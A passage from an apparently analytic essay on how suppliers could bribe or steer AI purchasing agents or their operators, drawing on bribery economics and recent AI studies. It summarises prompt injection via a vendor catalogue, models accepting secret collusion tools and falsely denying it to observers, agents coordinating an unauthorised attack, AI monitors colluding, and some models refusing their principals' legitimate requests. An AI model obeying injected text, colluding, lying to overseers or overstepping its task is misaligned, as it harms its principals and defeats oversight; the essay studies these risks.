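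Proof of a deviation can also raise the price of the bribe, because it leaves the supplier with incriminating material. A contractor who fears that the supplier will later use it to expose the deal or demand more favours will want more than *dF*. It isn't clear how much this adds to the price, since the supplier would usually incriminate itself by going public.

Risk aversion makes bribery without proof more expensive, for two reasons. First, the contractor's payment depends partly on luck, and Laffont and Martimort show that a risk-averse worker needs a premium to accept such a gamble. The price without proof is therefore more than three times the cost of the deviation. Second, punishment is uncertain, and a risk-averse contractor will count a 60% chance of losing 100 as worse than losing 60 for certain. Neither effect changes the covered price, because there the contractor knows that it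 will lose 100 and get paid. Proof therefore raises the price of covered acts in fewer cases than the formula implies.

In another version of the experiment, Abbink and colleagues added a 0.3% chance, each time an official accepted a transfer, that both players would lose all their earnings and have to leave. A pair whose official accepted a transfer in all 30 rounds faced a total risk of only 8.6%, and a steady exchange could raise each player's earnings by a third or more, so a risk-neutral pair would have continued. Yet the threat significantly reduced bribery, even though players typically underestimated the chance of discovery. The product *dF* may therefore understate how much a rare but severe penalty deters people. It is doubtful that this also applies to a company or an AI model.

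### A game between an election authority and a coercer

The closest published model of when to hide conduct from a briber concerns elections. *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting*, by Jamroga and Tabatabaei, models a game between an election authority and a coercer. The authority, acting for society, chooses how strongly to protect the secrecy of votes. The coercer, representing all possible bribers and intimidators acting together, chooses how many voters to bribe or threaten.

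Stronger protection costs the authority more to implement. If the coercer changes the result, society also suffers a loss, which the model assumes is larger than the cost of any protection. The coercer gains from a changed result but has to pay for each voter and needs a minimum number of voters to succeed. Paying for fewer or more than that wastes money, so the coercer targets either exactly that number or no one.

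Suppose first that the authority can buy perfect protection, under which the coercer cannot verify any votes and all attempts fail. There is then no stable pair of definite choices. If the authority protects the votes, the coercer stays away. If the coercer stays away, the authority would rather save the money. But if the authority saves the money, the coercer comes back. The only equilibrium has both sides choosing at random. Let *N* be the number of votes the coercer needs, *β* the bribe per vote, *G* the coercer's gain, *m* the cost of protection and *L* the loss to society. Then

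- the authority leaves the votes unprotected with probability *βN*/*G*, and
- the coercer attacks with probability *m*/*L*.

Each probability makes the other side indifferent between its two options. For instance, if the coercer needs 1,000 votes at 20 euros each and stands to gain 100,000 euros, the authority leaves the votes unprotected 20% of the time. If protection costs 50,000 euros and a changed result costs society a million euros, the coercer attacks 5% of the time. On average society loses 50,000 euros, the same as if the authority had bought the protection. Announcing a policy in advance makes no difference here.

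If the coercer can break the protection by spending enough, protection makes an attack more expensive but never stops a coercer who has decided to attack. If each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, the authority's spending can't change the result, so it spends nothing, the coercer attacks, and society loses the million.

An authority does better if it moves first and can't reverse its choice. It picks the cheapest protection that makes an attack unprofitable, and the coercer sees this and gives up. With the numbers above, breaking the protection must cost the coercer more than 80 euros per vote on top of the 20-euro bribe. If that protection costs 50,000 euros, society loses 50,000 instead of a million. The protection works only by deterrence, so the coercer has to know about it beforehand and believe it will stay in place.

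Jamroga and Tabatabaei then allow for uncertainty about how many votes the coercer needs. If both sides think any number between 800 and 1,200 is equally likely, the coercer will buy either 1,200 votes, to be safe, or none. A total cost of a little over 83 euros per vote, rather than 100, is now enough to keep the coercer away. In a version based on the normal distribution, greater uncertainty likewise reduces the protection the authority needs. Jamroga and Tabatabaei suggest that limiting very accurate public polls before an election might help.

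The point about commitment seems to apply to the purchasing agent too. If the hospital group decides to keep proofs from the supplier, it would do better to fix in advance which proofs exist and who can get them, and to tell suppliers so, than to rely on a rule the contractor can quietly relax.

But no one in the game has a legitimate need to see the conduct. The authority pays to install protection and suffers if the coercer changes the result, but otherwise it loses nothing by hiding the votes. This is reasonable for an election. The hospital group, however, would also stop noticing deviations that weren't caused by bribes. Adding that loss to the authority's payoff could reverse the advice. If hiding an agent's conduct does more harm through undetected errors than the bribes would have done, the hospital group should leave the conduct visible and tolerate some bribery.

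## Who takes the bribe: the operator or the model

So far the supplier has paid the contractor, a company that can receive money and has something to lose. But a purchasing agent also reads messages from suppliers, so the supplier could instead make its offer to the language model inside the agent. The penalty *F* then means something quite different, and the model may have no way to pass on a proof.

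### Paying the operator

A bribed contractor has to make the agent favour the supplier, which seems to take very little instruction. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend flights for a travel company that earns a commission from certain airlines. The system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) suggested, but did not require, giving those airlines priority. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

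The travel company isn't necessarily taking a bribe. An airline can usually write a commission into an ordinary contract and sue if the company cheats, so it has little need for cryptographic proof. Customers may still lose out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a human agent may not secretly benefit, while an AI agent seems to be allowed to. According to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026), developers and deployers aren't required to disclose such conflicts of interest. *F* is close to zero in these lawful or unregulated cases. Transferable proof matters most for payments that both sides have to hide.

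A contractor that takes a hidden payment faces the full *F* described earlier and would probably lose some other clients too. The bribe may instead go to a single engineer who can edit the agent's instructions. The engineer risks a job and perhaps prosecution, but not the company's other contracts. An engineer who is about to leave, or a contractor close to bankruptcy, has less to lose and will accept a smaller bribe.

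The results from Wu and colleagues also suggest a limit to what the contractor can prove. An attestation of the altered instructions would show the supplier that the contractor had tried to steer the agent. But a model that follows such a suggestion only 28% of the time would often ignore it, so the supplier would want proof of the ranking as well. The model's tendency to ignore suggestions protects the hospital group only if the contractor can't work around it, and the contractor could switch to a more compliant model, turn the suggestion into an order, or reorder the results with ordinary code after the model has finished.

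### Making the offer to the model

Suppose the supplier instead writes to the purchasing agent, offering to put 500 euros in a digital wallet, or to send a missing document at once, if the agent ranks its pumps first. No court can fine or imprison a model. The contractor can retrain, restrict or replace it, but whether a given model acts to avoid that is an empirical question. The contractor pays the damages and loses the contract but received none of the bribe, so it has good reason to help the hospital group catch the deviation.

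The model's training probably holds it back more than any expected punishment does. Let *r* be the smallest payment that overcomes this training, and suppose the risk of being caught doesn't affect the model's choice. Then *r* replaces *dF* in the earlier formula. With the earlier figures for how well the supplier can see the favour (*h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6), the price is 3*r* without proof and *r* with it. Coverage doesn't change this price, because even certain detection wouldn't deter such a model. The hospital group can still use proof to block the order or to have the contractor remove a model that takes bribes.

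The supplier would have reason to want proof from a model too, since models sometimes report doing things they haven't done. But the model may be unable to supply it, because the attestation key belongs to the hardware and the contractor's software controls where the signed documents go. Unless the agent can obtain its own attestations and send them to outsiders, the supplier has to rely on the model's unverified report.

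### Hostile text is not a bribe

A supplier can also put instructions into material the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above market price before the monthly review.

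When a vendor gets its favour through an injected instruction, nobody has accepted a payment. The vendor doesn't need proof of compliance, because there is no promise to enforce and it can see the orders arriving. An injected message that offered the model something in return would be a bribe, even though it came through the same channel. The distinction depends on whether the agent follows the text because it mistakes it for a legitimate instruction or because it wants what the text offers.

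Injection reduces demand for bribes, because few suppliers will pay for a favour they can get free. In an experiment with simulated users, *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) found that a provider could plant text that influenced the agent's advice and, through it, the user's decision. The promoted options still met the users' core requirements, so a proof of compliance would probably not cover this kind of steering.

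### Experiments with side offers

The experiments that come closest to bribing a model offer it an unfair advantage instead of money. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) describes such experiments in two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In *Cleanup*, they collect apples and share the work of cleaning a river. One player was offered either a private channel to another player or secret hints for both of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

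Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. But when the researchers left out the wording about unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Wording that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. A real briber would choose the wording that works, so a model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is weak evidence that it would refuse a bribe.

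Zeng and Rudzicz also tested a warning that accepting could lead to disqualification or lost points, the nearest thing in the game to *F*. Three small models accepted between 55% and 100% of offers that raised ethical concerns without the warning, and between 33% and 65% with it. Another model, Mixtral, went from never accepting the hints to accepting them 52% of the time when the warning was added. Threatened penalties seem to deter some models, but not reliably.

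Four small models then played the games with the tools. In *Liar's Bar*, about 74% of the private messages contained a pact not to challenge each other. The colluders' rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, and their score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. Challenges are visible to all players, so each partner could see whether the other had kept the pact, as the firms could in the bribery game. The experiment did not test whether the pacts would have held without that evidence.

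In a further test, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted every neutrally worded offer of the channel when the prompt didn't mention an observer. Zeng and Rudzicz then asked models that had accepted a tool whether they had done so. The models almost never denied accepting it if the observer could check the record. If the observer could see only the model's own report, Sonnet 5 denied it every time, while Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel in 47% of cases without a penalty but in only 13% with one. Sonnet 5 also made false denials about some fair tools, so it wasn't just hiding collusion. These results support giving the hospital group a record it can check, but they don't show whether models would accept more offers if the briber could check the record too.

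In Margolin's *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a working manuscript, the offer comes from an outsider. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, plays a bank's silver trader in a simulation built on chats from a real price-fixing case. An agent at another bank asks it to help move the price at the expense of clients with standing orders to buy or sell at certain prices. The study ran ten episodes for each wording of the request, with six requests per episode.

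| What the other bank added to its request | Share of requests the model went along with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Both banks will gain | 10% |
| Both will gain, thanks to you | 18% |
| Both banks will otherwise lose | 25% |
| Both will otherwise lose, and it depends on you | 33% |

A promise of shared gain, the wording most like a bribe, had an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. Talk of losses and blame worked better. But the promised gain would have gone to the bank the model worked for, so accepting it would be closer to colluding on an employer's behalf than to betraying the employer for a private reward. The score also counts any trade in the requested direction, whatever the reason.

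Only one of the experiments discussed here used real money. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a humorous paper, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a prepaid card with five dollars on it and asked them to spend it however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three donated the money to charity, one of them with a human completing the checkout. The agents that refused mostly cited security rules or said they had no use for purchases. One thought the gift was credit card fraud, and another had noticed the draft of the paper in its working folder. The agents weren't asked for a favour in return, so the refusals provide little evidence about loyalty. They do suggest that cash would work poorly as a bribe for many current agents.

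Help with a task may be a more effective bribe than money. Margolin recounts a July 2026 incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Agents working on separate tasks set up an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate an attack on outside infrastructure. Some agents left their own objectives to join in. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Nobody had paid these agents. If the prospect of finishing a task can draw an agent into an attack, a supplier might be able to bribe a stuck agent by offering it the document it needs.

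### Corruption and disloyalty without a bribe

Other studies measure whether models abuse a position of trust when nobody outside the simulation offers them a bribe. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play ministries, courts, central banks and other institutions under three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal. A separate model marked signs of corruption in the transcripts. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the roles, one of ten communist runs, no socialist runs and six of ten federal runs had at least one case of core corruption, such as bribery, theft or favouritism, that was serious enough to count. For GPT-5 mini, the shares were 75%, 30% and 42%. One small Qwen model had such a case in every run under every system.

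Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under every system. This is plausible and fits the emphasis on institutions in the economics of corruption. But the three systems differ in their rosters (21 to 28 agents), chains of command and economies, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The worst system also differs between the two models above. With only 8 to 12 runs in each condition, a few unusual runs could change the results. The published rates don't separate bribery from other kinds of corruption, and the experiment didn't vary what a briber could verify.

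Three benchmarks put the model in a position more like the purchasing agent's, acting for one party while talking to another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a used car without revealing the owner's lowest price. Nine models failed in less than 20% of cases, and three failed in 54% to 75%. Those three failed mainly because they refused legitimate requests from their own principal. They were rarely disloyal, leaking secrets in about 3% of cases, compared with 12% for the better group.

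Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models in 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds and hospital bills. Depending on the model, between 6% and 75% of negotiations ended with the right outcome and no serious breach of duty. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. Liu also scripted the other side to exploit any disclosure, so a single sentence revealing the principal's limit wiped out the whole gain from bargaining. The other side's tactics included false deadlines, invented legal limits and injected instructions, but never a payment to the agent. The injected instructions succeeded in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them, depending on the model. Liu ran most of the models with reasoning switched off, so they may do better in normal use.

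Larger commercial models seem more careful than small open ones. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored how much exploitable information models' replies gave away. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 11% and GPT-5.5 scored 19%, while three small open models scored between 37% and 58%. When the researchers mixed manipulative claims into the evidence, the two commercial models still made the right decision 88% and 84% of the time. Further training cut one small model's leakage score from 37% to 6%, so training can reduce at least this kind of disloyalty.

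The three benchmarks show that outsiders can often get information or concessions from an agent without offering anything in return. Like injection, this limits what a bribe is worth. None of the benchmarks shows what a model would do for a reward.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments has an outsider pay a model real money to deviate, and none varies whether the model can prove to the outsider that it did. The nearest evidence on enforceability comes from lawful contracts. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models playing employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and models that deliberated more came closer to what economic theory predicts. This suggests that models offering bribes would value proof, but it is weaker evidence about whether proof makes a model more willing to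 take a bribe.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by giving a purchasing agent a real budget and having a supplier offer it something useful for its task in return for an order. In one version the supplier would accept the agent's word, and in another it would hand over the bribe only in exchange for a signed record. Researchers could also vary whether the principal receives the record. If the model route follows the bargaining theory, the signed record should increase completed bribes most where the supplier couldn't otherwise see the favour, and the principal's access should reduce them only in models whose behaviour depends on the risk of being caught.

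### Which route matters more

For now, bribing the operator probably matters more than bribing the model. A contractor who operates the agent can use money, wait for a later payment and arrange for the supplier to receive a proof. Wu and colleagues have shown that a mild suggestion in the system prompt is enough to change what many models recommend. An outsider who approaches the model directly has to find an offer it will act on, and usually can't be sure that the same instance will still be running when the payment is due. The supplier may also be able to get the same favour through prompt injection with little effort.

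This ranking depends on how companies deploy agents, and it could change quickly. A purchasing agent with its own budget and a memory that lasts between orders could receive a payment and use it later. Training an agent to maximise its earnings could make a side payment look like success at the task, and paying AI systems for good conduct, as some have proposed, would also give models something of their own to bargain over. The most important change for proof would be letting agents obtain and send signed records of their own actions. A supplier could then deal with the model without the contractor's knowledge. Raising the penalties on the contractor would deter such a bribe only by giving the contractor more reason to watch its agent.

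## How many buyers there are and whether they can outpay the principal

In the example with a detection chance of 0.6, steering the purchasing agent costs a supplier 180 without proof, 100 with proof that covers the act, and 60 with proof that doesn't. A fall from 180 to 100 does no harm if nobody would pay 100. The hospital group therefore needs some idea of how many outsiders would want to steer the agent and how much it is worth to them.

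### One buyer or twenty

Call the most that a buyer would pay for a deviation its value. Values differ from buyer to buyer, and the exponential distribution is a simple way to describe them. It makes small values common and large ones rare, and it needs only one number, the mean *m*. The chance that a given buyer's value exceeds a price *p* is e^(−*p*/*m*). With *N* buyers whose values are independent, the chance that at least one can meet the price is

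1 − (1 − e^(−*p*/*m*))^*N*.

Let *m* be 40, in the same invented units as the contractor's penalty of 100.

| Price of the deviation | Chance that one buyer can pay | Chance that at least one of twenty can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (no proof) | 1.1% | 20% |
| 100 (proof, act covered) | 8.2% | 82% |
| 60 (proof, act not covered) | 22.3% | 99.4% |

Under the decision rule, proof is worth having if it cuts the cost of unbribed deviations by more than it raises the cost of bribed ones. Suppose a deviation costs the hospital group 500, and proof cuts the share of orders with an unbribed deviation from 15% to 2%. That saves 0.13 × 500 = 65 per order. If there is one buyer and the proof covers the act, the chance of a bribed deviation rises from 1.1% to 8.2%. This adds a cost of about 35, so proof is worth having. If the proof doesn't cover the act, the chance rises to 22.3% and the added cost is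 about 106, so proof isn't worth having. With twenty buyers, the added cost is about 310 even if the proof covers the act.

With only two buyers, proof already costs more than it saves for a covered act, since the added bribery costs about 68 and the saving is still 65. The added cost peaks at around 320 with 27 buyers and then falls, because in a large enough group someone would have paid 180 even without proof. From 183 buyers on, proof is worth having again, but by then someone can afford the deviation in 87% of orders without any proof, and the hospital group should probably not let the agent place them.

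All of this assumes that proof lowers the price. But at a detection chance of 0.25, proof raises the price of a covered act from 75 to 100, and having more buyers then strengthens the case for proof. With twenty buyers, at least one could afford the act in 96% of orders without proof and 82% with it, so proof saves another 72 on top of the 65.

Assuming that the suppliers' values are independent probably overstates how much the danger grows with their number. When a hospital group places an unusually large order, it is large for every supplier, so their values rise together. If all twenty suppliers had exactly the same value, they would be no more dangerous than one.

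### What sets the number of buyers

An agent that orders sutures from three approved suppliers deals with few outsiders who could gain from influencing it. An agent that invites open bids for everything the hospital group uses may deal with hundreds, although only pump sellers will pay to influence an order for pumps. The hospital group can therefore limit *N* by restricting whom the agent deals with, but it will miss some good offers.

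A supplier also has to find someone to bribe. It may not know which contractor runs the agent or which engineer can change the instructions, and approaching the wrong person could expose it. Suppose each of the twenty suppliers has a one in ten chance of making contact safely. The chance that at least one can make contact and pay is then 2.2% at a price of 180 and 15.2% at a price of 100. The added bribery from a covered act costs about 65, so proof just breaks even. Keeping the contractor's identity confidential could matter as much as limiting the number of suppliers. Brokers who know both sides would undo some of this protection, as they do in vote buying.

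Copies complicate the count further. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. Months later, nobody can establish which of the many AI systems involved decided to use a defence contractor's network. Agents that copy, split and vanish are hard to punish individually. They are also convenient to bribe, because an offer that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the others. A supplier could test the wording of a bribe on a small order, then use it at every hospital that runs the same model.

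Bribing an operator offers a similar economy of scale. Suppose one engineer maintains the instructions that ten hospital groups share, and a supplier would gain equally from steering the agent at each of them. The supplier's mean value rises from 40 to 400, but the engineer still has only one job to lose. If the price stays at 100, the chance that a single supplier can pay it rises from 8.2% to 78%. *N* hasn't changed, but each successful deal now affects ten hospital groups instead of one.

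Having many potential bribers may instead lead a contractor to turn down a small bribe today, because it expects a stream of future bribes and would lose them all if the hospital group dismissed it. The hospital group would not want to rely on this, though. Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, given at MIT, describes a similar effect in a study of an Indian employment programme. When theft from one type of project became more lucrative, officials stole less from another type, apparently to protect the more valuable opportunity.

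### Paying the contractor to stay honest

The hospital group could try to outbid the suppliers by making the contract too valuable to risk. The standard argument comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. An enforcer, such as a police officer or auditor, earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. Someone offers a bribe *b*, and the employer detects corruption with probability *d* and dismisses anyone it catches. If the enforcer keeps the bribe in either case, honesty is at least as good as corruption when

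*w* ≥ *b* + (1 − *d*)*w* + *dv*,

which simplifies to *w* − *v* ≥ *b*/*d*.

The wage must therefore exceed the enforcer's next best wage by at least *b*/*d*. At a detection chance of 0.6, deterring a bribe of 90 takes a premium of 150. Olken assumes that a detected enforcer also loses the bribe and so derives a smaller premium, *b*(1 − *d*)/*d*, which is 60 in this example. Olken's version applies to a contractor only if the hospital group or a court can recover the bribe, which may be difficult when a supplier pays through a middleman abroad.

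Evidence from hospital purchasing suggests that a premium helps only when there is some chance of detection. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied the prices that public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for basic, uniform supplies. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the 1996–97 crackdown, then rose somewhat but stayed 10% below their pre-crackdown level. In the first phase, when officials could expect the most auditing, procurement officers' wages made no difference to the fall in prices. In the later phase, when auditing was intermediate, 10% higher wages were associated with prices more than 2% lower.

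This fits the formula. When detection is almost certain, an ordinary wage may be enough to deter the bribe, and when detection is very unlikely, no affordable premium will be. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief on public hospitals, similarly concludes that higher wages are likely to be ineffective where corrupt officials go unpunished. But prices measure bribery only indirectly, and a purchasing officer's career differs from a software company's contract.

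The premium depends on the number of buyers. For a 95% chance that none of twenty suppliers can afford a deviation, the hospital group needs the price to be about 239, compared with 120 for a single supplier. Without proof, a detection chance of 0.6 makes the price 1.8 times the contractor's total loss *F*, so *F* has to be about 133. The contractor already stands to lose 100, so the hospital group has to add a premium of 33. With transferable proof, which suppliers can see, *F* has to be 239 for a covered act and 398 for an uncovered one. That raises the premium to 139 for a covered act and 298 for an uncovered one.

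The required price only doubled when there were twenty times as many suppliers, but this result depends on the exponential distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. A single supplier whose survival depends on winning the order could be willing to pay far more than any of these figures.

The hospital group also has to pay continually, whereas a supplier pays once and chooses when. Suppose the contract covers 50 orders and pays the contractor a premium of 3 on each. Before the first order, the contractor has 150 to lose, enough to deter a bribe of 90. With ten orders left, it has only 30 to lose, enough to deter a bribe of 18, so a patient supplier can wait until late in the contract. The hospital group could hold back the whole 150 until the contract ends, but it would then be tempted to invent a breach just before the payment fell due. Olken raises a similar problem with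 Becker and Stigler's suggestion that the employer sell the job for the value of the premium, because the state could collect the fee and then dismiss people without cause.

### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

Whether a buyer can outpay the hospital group depends on the favour. In the calculation above, a deviation costs the hospital group 500 and is worth only 40 to the average buyer. Those numbers suit a favour such as ignoring complaints about a faulty batch, which can hurt patients badly without earning the supplier much. A steered order may be worth more to the supplier than it costs the hospital group. In the earlier pump example, the bribing supplier sold for 391,000 euros and the hospital group overpaid by 19,000. If a tenth of the price is profit, the supplier gains 39,100 euros, much of it from business taken from the rival, which has no say in what the hospital group pays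 its contractor. The supplier can therefore afford to offer twice what the hospital group would lose.

The supplier also receives the whole gain, while many people share the loss. If the group runs twenty hospitals, each loses 950 euros, so no single manager has much reason to investigate, while the supplier's sales director has a strong reason to pursue the deal. This is the usual explanation of why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake often beat large groups with more at stake in total.

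Favours may also cost far less than they are worth. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004), a working paper on the bribery of committees, cites US data in which certain interest groups received political benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. Most political spending is lawful, and researchers disagree about how to explain the ratio, but it is still a reason not to assume that a buyer has to offer anything near the value of what it gets.

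Dal Bó describes how a buyer can capture a committee for almost nothing. Three neighbours jointly own a green that a developer wants to buy cheaply and build on. Each neighbour would lose an amount *L* from the sale, which needs two votes. The developer promises each of them a penny for voting yes, plus *L* if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive can't change the result and may as well take the penny, while one whose vote is decisive is fully compensated. So all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes. This works under any majority rule short of unanimity, but the developer has to see how everyone voted. If it can pay only for each neighbour's own vote, or only according to the result, it has to spend about 2*L*.

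If the hospital group tries to protect large orders by having three agents vote on them, a transferable proof of each agent's vote would let a supplier promise these bribes to the three operators. A proof showing only that a majority approved the order would be safer. Requiring unanimity would be safer still, since every vote would then be decisive, but any one operator could block a good purchase.

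However, hiding the other votes doesn't make a committee expensive to bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider three members who each lose between 0 and 1 if the buyer gets its way. Only the member knows the size of that loss, and the buyer can pay each member only for that member's own vote. Offering 1 to each of two members would guarantee two votes at a total cost of 2, but bribing all three costs only about 8/9. A member accepts if the bribe exceeds the loss multiplied by the chance that the vote is decisive. If members accept whenever their loss is below a cutoff *t*, that chance is 2*t*(1 − *t*). A member whose loss is exactly *t* then needs a bribe of 2*t*²(1 − *t*), which is never more than 8/27. A bribe slightly above 8/27 therefore wins over all three members, because each extra vote the buyer gets makes the others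 less likely to be decisive.

Both results assume separate voters who each have something to lose. Three copies of one model under one contractor hardly meet that assumption, because a single change to their shared instructions could alter all three votes. The hospital group would need different operators, and preferably different models, to get even a committee's limited protection.

### Selection, retraining and withdrawal

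The hospital group doesn't have to match every offer, because it can choose which agent to use. It could send fake bribe offers to candidate models, or have a third party make such offers to candidate contractors, and reject those that accept. In experiments by Zeng and Rudzicz, the wording of an offer strongly affected whether models accepted unfair help, so the tests would have to include offers phrased as ordinary business.

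If a model fails, retraining can make it harder to bribe. Suppose the smallest payment that overcomes a model's training is 60 and retraining raises it to 180. If the model can prove what it did, the chance that at least one of twenty buyers can pay enough falls from 99.4% to 20%. Copies of the model make a successful bribe easy to repeat, but they also all carry the retraining, which the developer pays for once, whereas suppliers have to find more money for every deviation. Retraining gives little protection against a bribed contractor, which can work around the model.

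Withdrawal removes a disloyal model even if the threat of it didn't deter the model. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this kind of selection among competing AI variants, which grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share *x* to humans, while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread exactly when *σq* < *x*. If *x* is 0.3 and monitors remove three quarters of a detected variant's resources, they need to detect at least 40% of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading.

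The result is less reassuring if the monitors come from the same AI population, because detection then falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*), where *z* is the misaligned share of that population. In this example, if *q*₀ is 0.8, misaligned variants die out when their share is below one half and take over when it is above. A hospital group that uses copies of its purchasing agent to audit that agent may have a similar problem, since an offer that persuades the purchasing copy could also persuade the auditing copy.

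All these measures require the hospital group to discover at least some deviations, and proof helps with those it covers. But a model that takes bribes only for uncovered acts would pass every proof and survive selection, possibly with a better record than an honest model that makes mistakes.

### Paying AI systems for good conduct

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying the AI system itself. It considers an AI that secretly pursues its own aims but is too weak to have a good chance of taking power. The developer would promise to donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests if the AI stopped sabotaging work, revealed how it could deceive the developer, or reported security holes. The developer would release part of the money when it could partly confirm that the AI had cooperated. Most would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until better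 tools allowed a fuller investigation of the AI's stored records.

An AI cannot sue a developer that breaks a promise to it. To address this, Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, proposes that the developer sign contracts with several people the AI trusts. Each would publicly recommend that the AI cooperate. If the AI cooperated and wanted the money spent in an acceptable way, the developer would owe these people money, which they would promise to spend as the AI wished. No court would enforce their promise, so the AI would have to trust them, but it would not have to trust the developer or expect courts to recognise its own rights. Nardo lists verifying the AI's compliance as an open problem.

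Both proposals are meant for misaligned AIs that might endanger their developers, and neither deals with outside bribers. For a purchasing agent, the hospital group or its contractor would reward the model for honest orders. This would be a wage premium for a model and would have the same disadvantage, because the principal has to reward good conduct all the time while the supplier needs only one deviation.

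The comparison changes if the hospital group pays for information. Redwood Research notes in a footnote that a developer may need to pay only one or a few AIs for their help, whereas a besieged city would have to buy off every potential traitor. Similarly, if a supplier approaches many copies of an agent, the hospital group needs only one to report the offer, while the supplier has to keep them all quiet. A reward for reporting bribe offers could therefore be much cheaper than a premium on every order, provided that the copies respond to rewards and can show that the offer was real.

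That proviso is a serious one. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the objection that a model paid for evidence of its own scheming might scheme in order to sell the evidence. A purchasing agent could likewise invite bribes in order to report them. The article also notes that nobody knows whether a deal with one chat instance binds any other instance of the model. Researchers often deceive models in tests, so a model has good reason to doubt that an offer of payment is genuine.

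It is also unclear whether money adds much. Transformer recounts an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish in which Claude 3 Opus could object to a task it disliked instead of misleading the experimenters. When they offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice, it took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid. But the offer of money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to raise its objection with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If this holds more widely, the hospital group can't buy an agent's loyalty with money, and a supplier would also struggle to bribe it. The evidence for this is thin, since the experiment covered one older model and one kind of task.

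In the comments on Nardo's proposal, Stephen Fowler argues that research on credible commitments to AIs makes blackmail threats more credible and gives a capable AI more ways to manipulate people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the related concern that if the United States could make credible commitments about how it would use powerful AI, adversaries might find it easier to coerce it into particular commitments. Another commenter, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, objects that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain more by breaking a deal than humans can offer. Nardo replies that the proposal is for AIs without a decisive advantage over humans. A purchasing agent has no such advantage, but a milder form of the objection still applies, because a supplier may offer it more than the hospital group does.

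The larger problem for a hospital group is that paying the agent for good conduct would require much of what a briber needs. Someone has to establish what the agent did, hold the money and spend it on the agent's behalf. If the agent receives a transferable proof of each honest order to claim its reward, it will also have one to show a supplier when an order is dishonest. A trustee who can spend money for the agent could also accept a supplier's money, unless the trustee checks where money comes from.

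The "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel and colleagues propose would combine these features. AIs would run it, identifiable humans would own it, and it could hold property and make contracts. Every official action would carry a digital certificate identifying the corporation. Because the AIs would need its money and computing power for their goals, they would have reason to avoid paying damages and to keep out AIs with different aims. The penalty *F* would then directly affect the AI side of the deal, which it may not do for a model that owns nothing. But the corporation could also accept money from a supplier, and its certificates would help the supplier confirm which corporation had placed the order.

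Delaying the reward could let the principal verify compliance without giving bribers equally useful proof. Under Redwood Research's scheme, the developer can wait for years and then inspect records that never leave its possession. A supplier bribing the agent for a pump order wants the order this quarter and has no access to those records, so this verification would help it very little. But an agent that values money now much more than money later will heavily discount the delayed reward, and the supplier can pay at once.

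## Threats that depend on seeing compliance

An outsider who can't afford to bribe the contractor may still be able to threaten it, because the outsider pays nothing if the contractor gives in. In the hospital example, a supplier might hold files stolen from the contractor and say it will publish them unless the agent orders the supplier's pumps. But the supplier still needs some way to tell whether the contractor gave in.

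### What a threat needs

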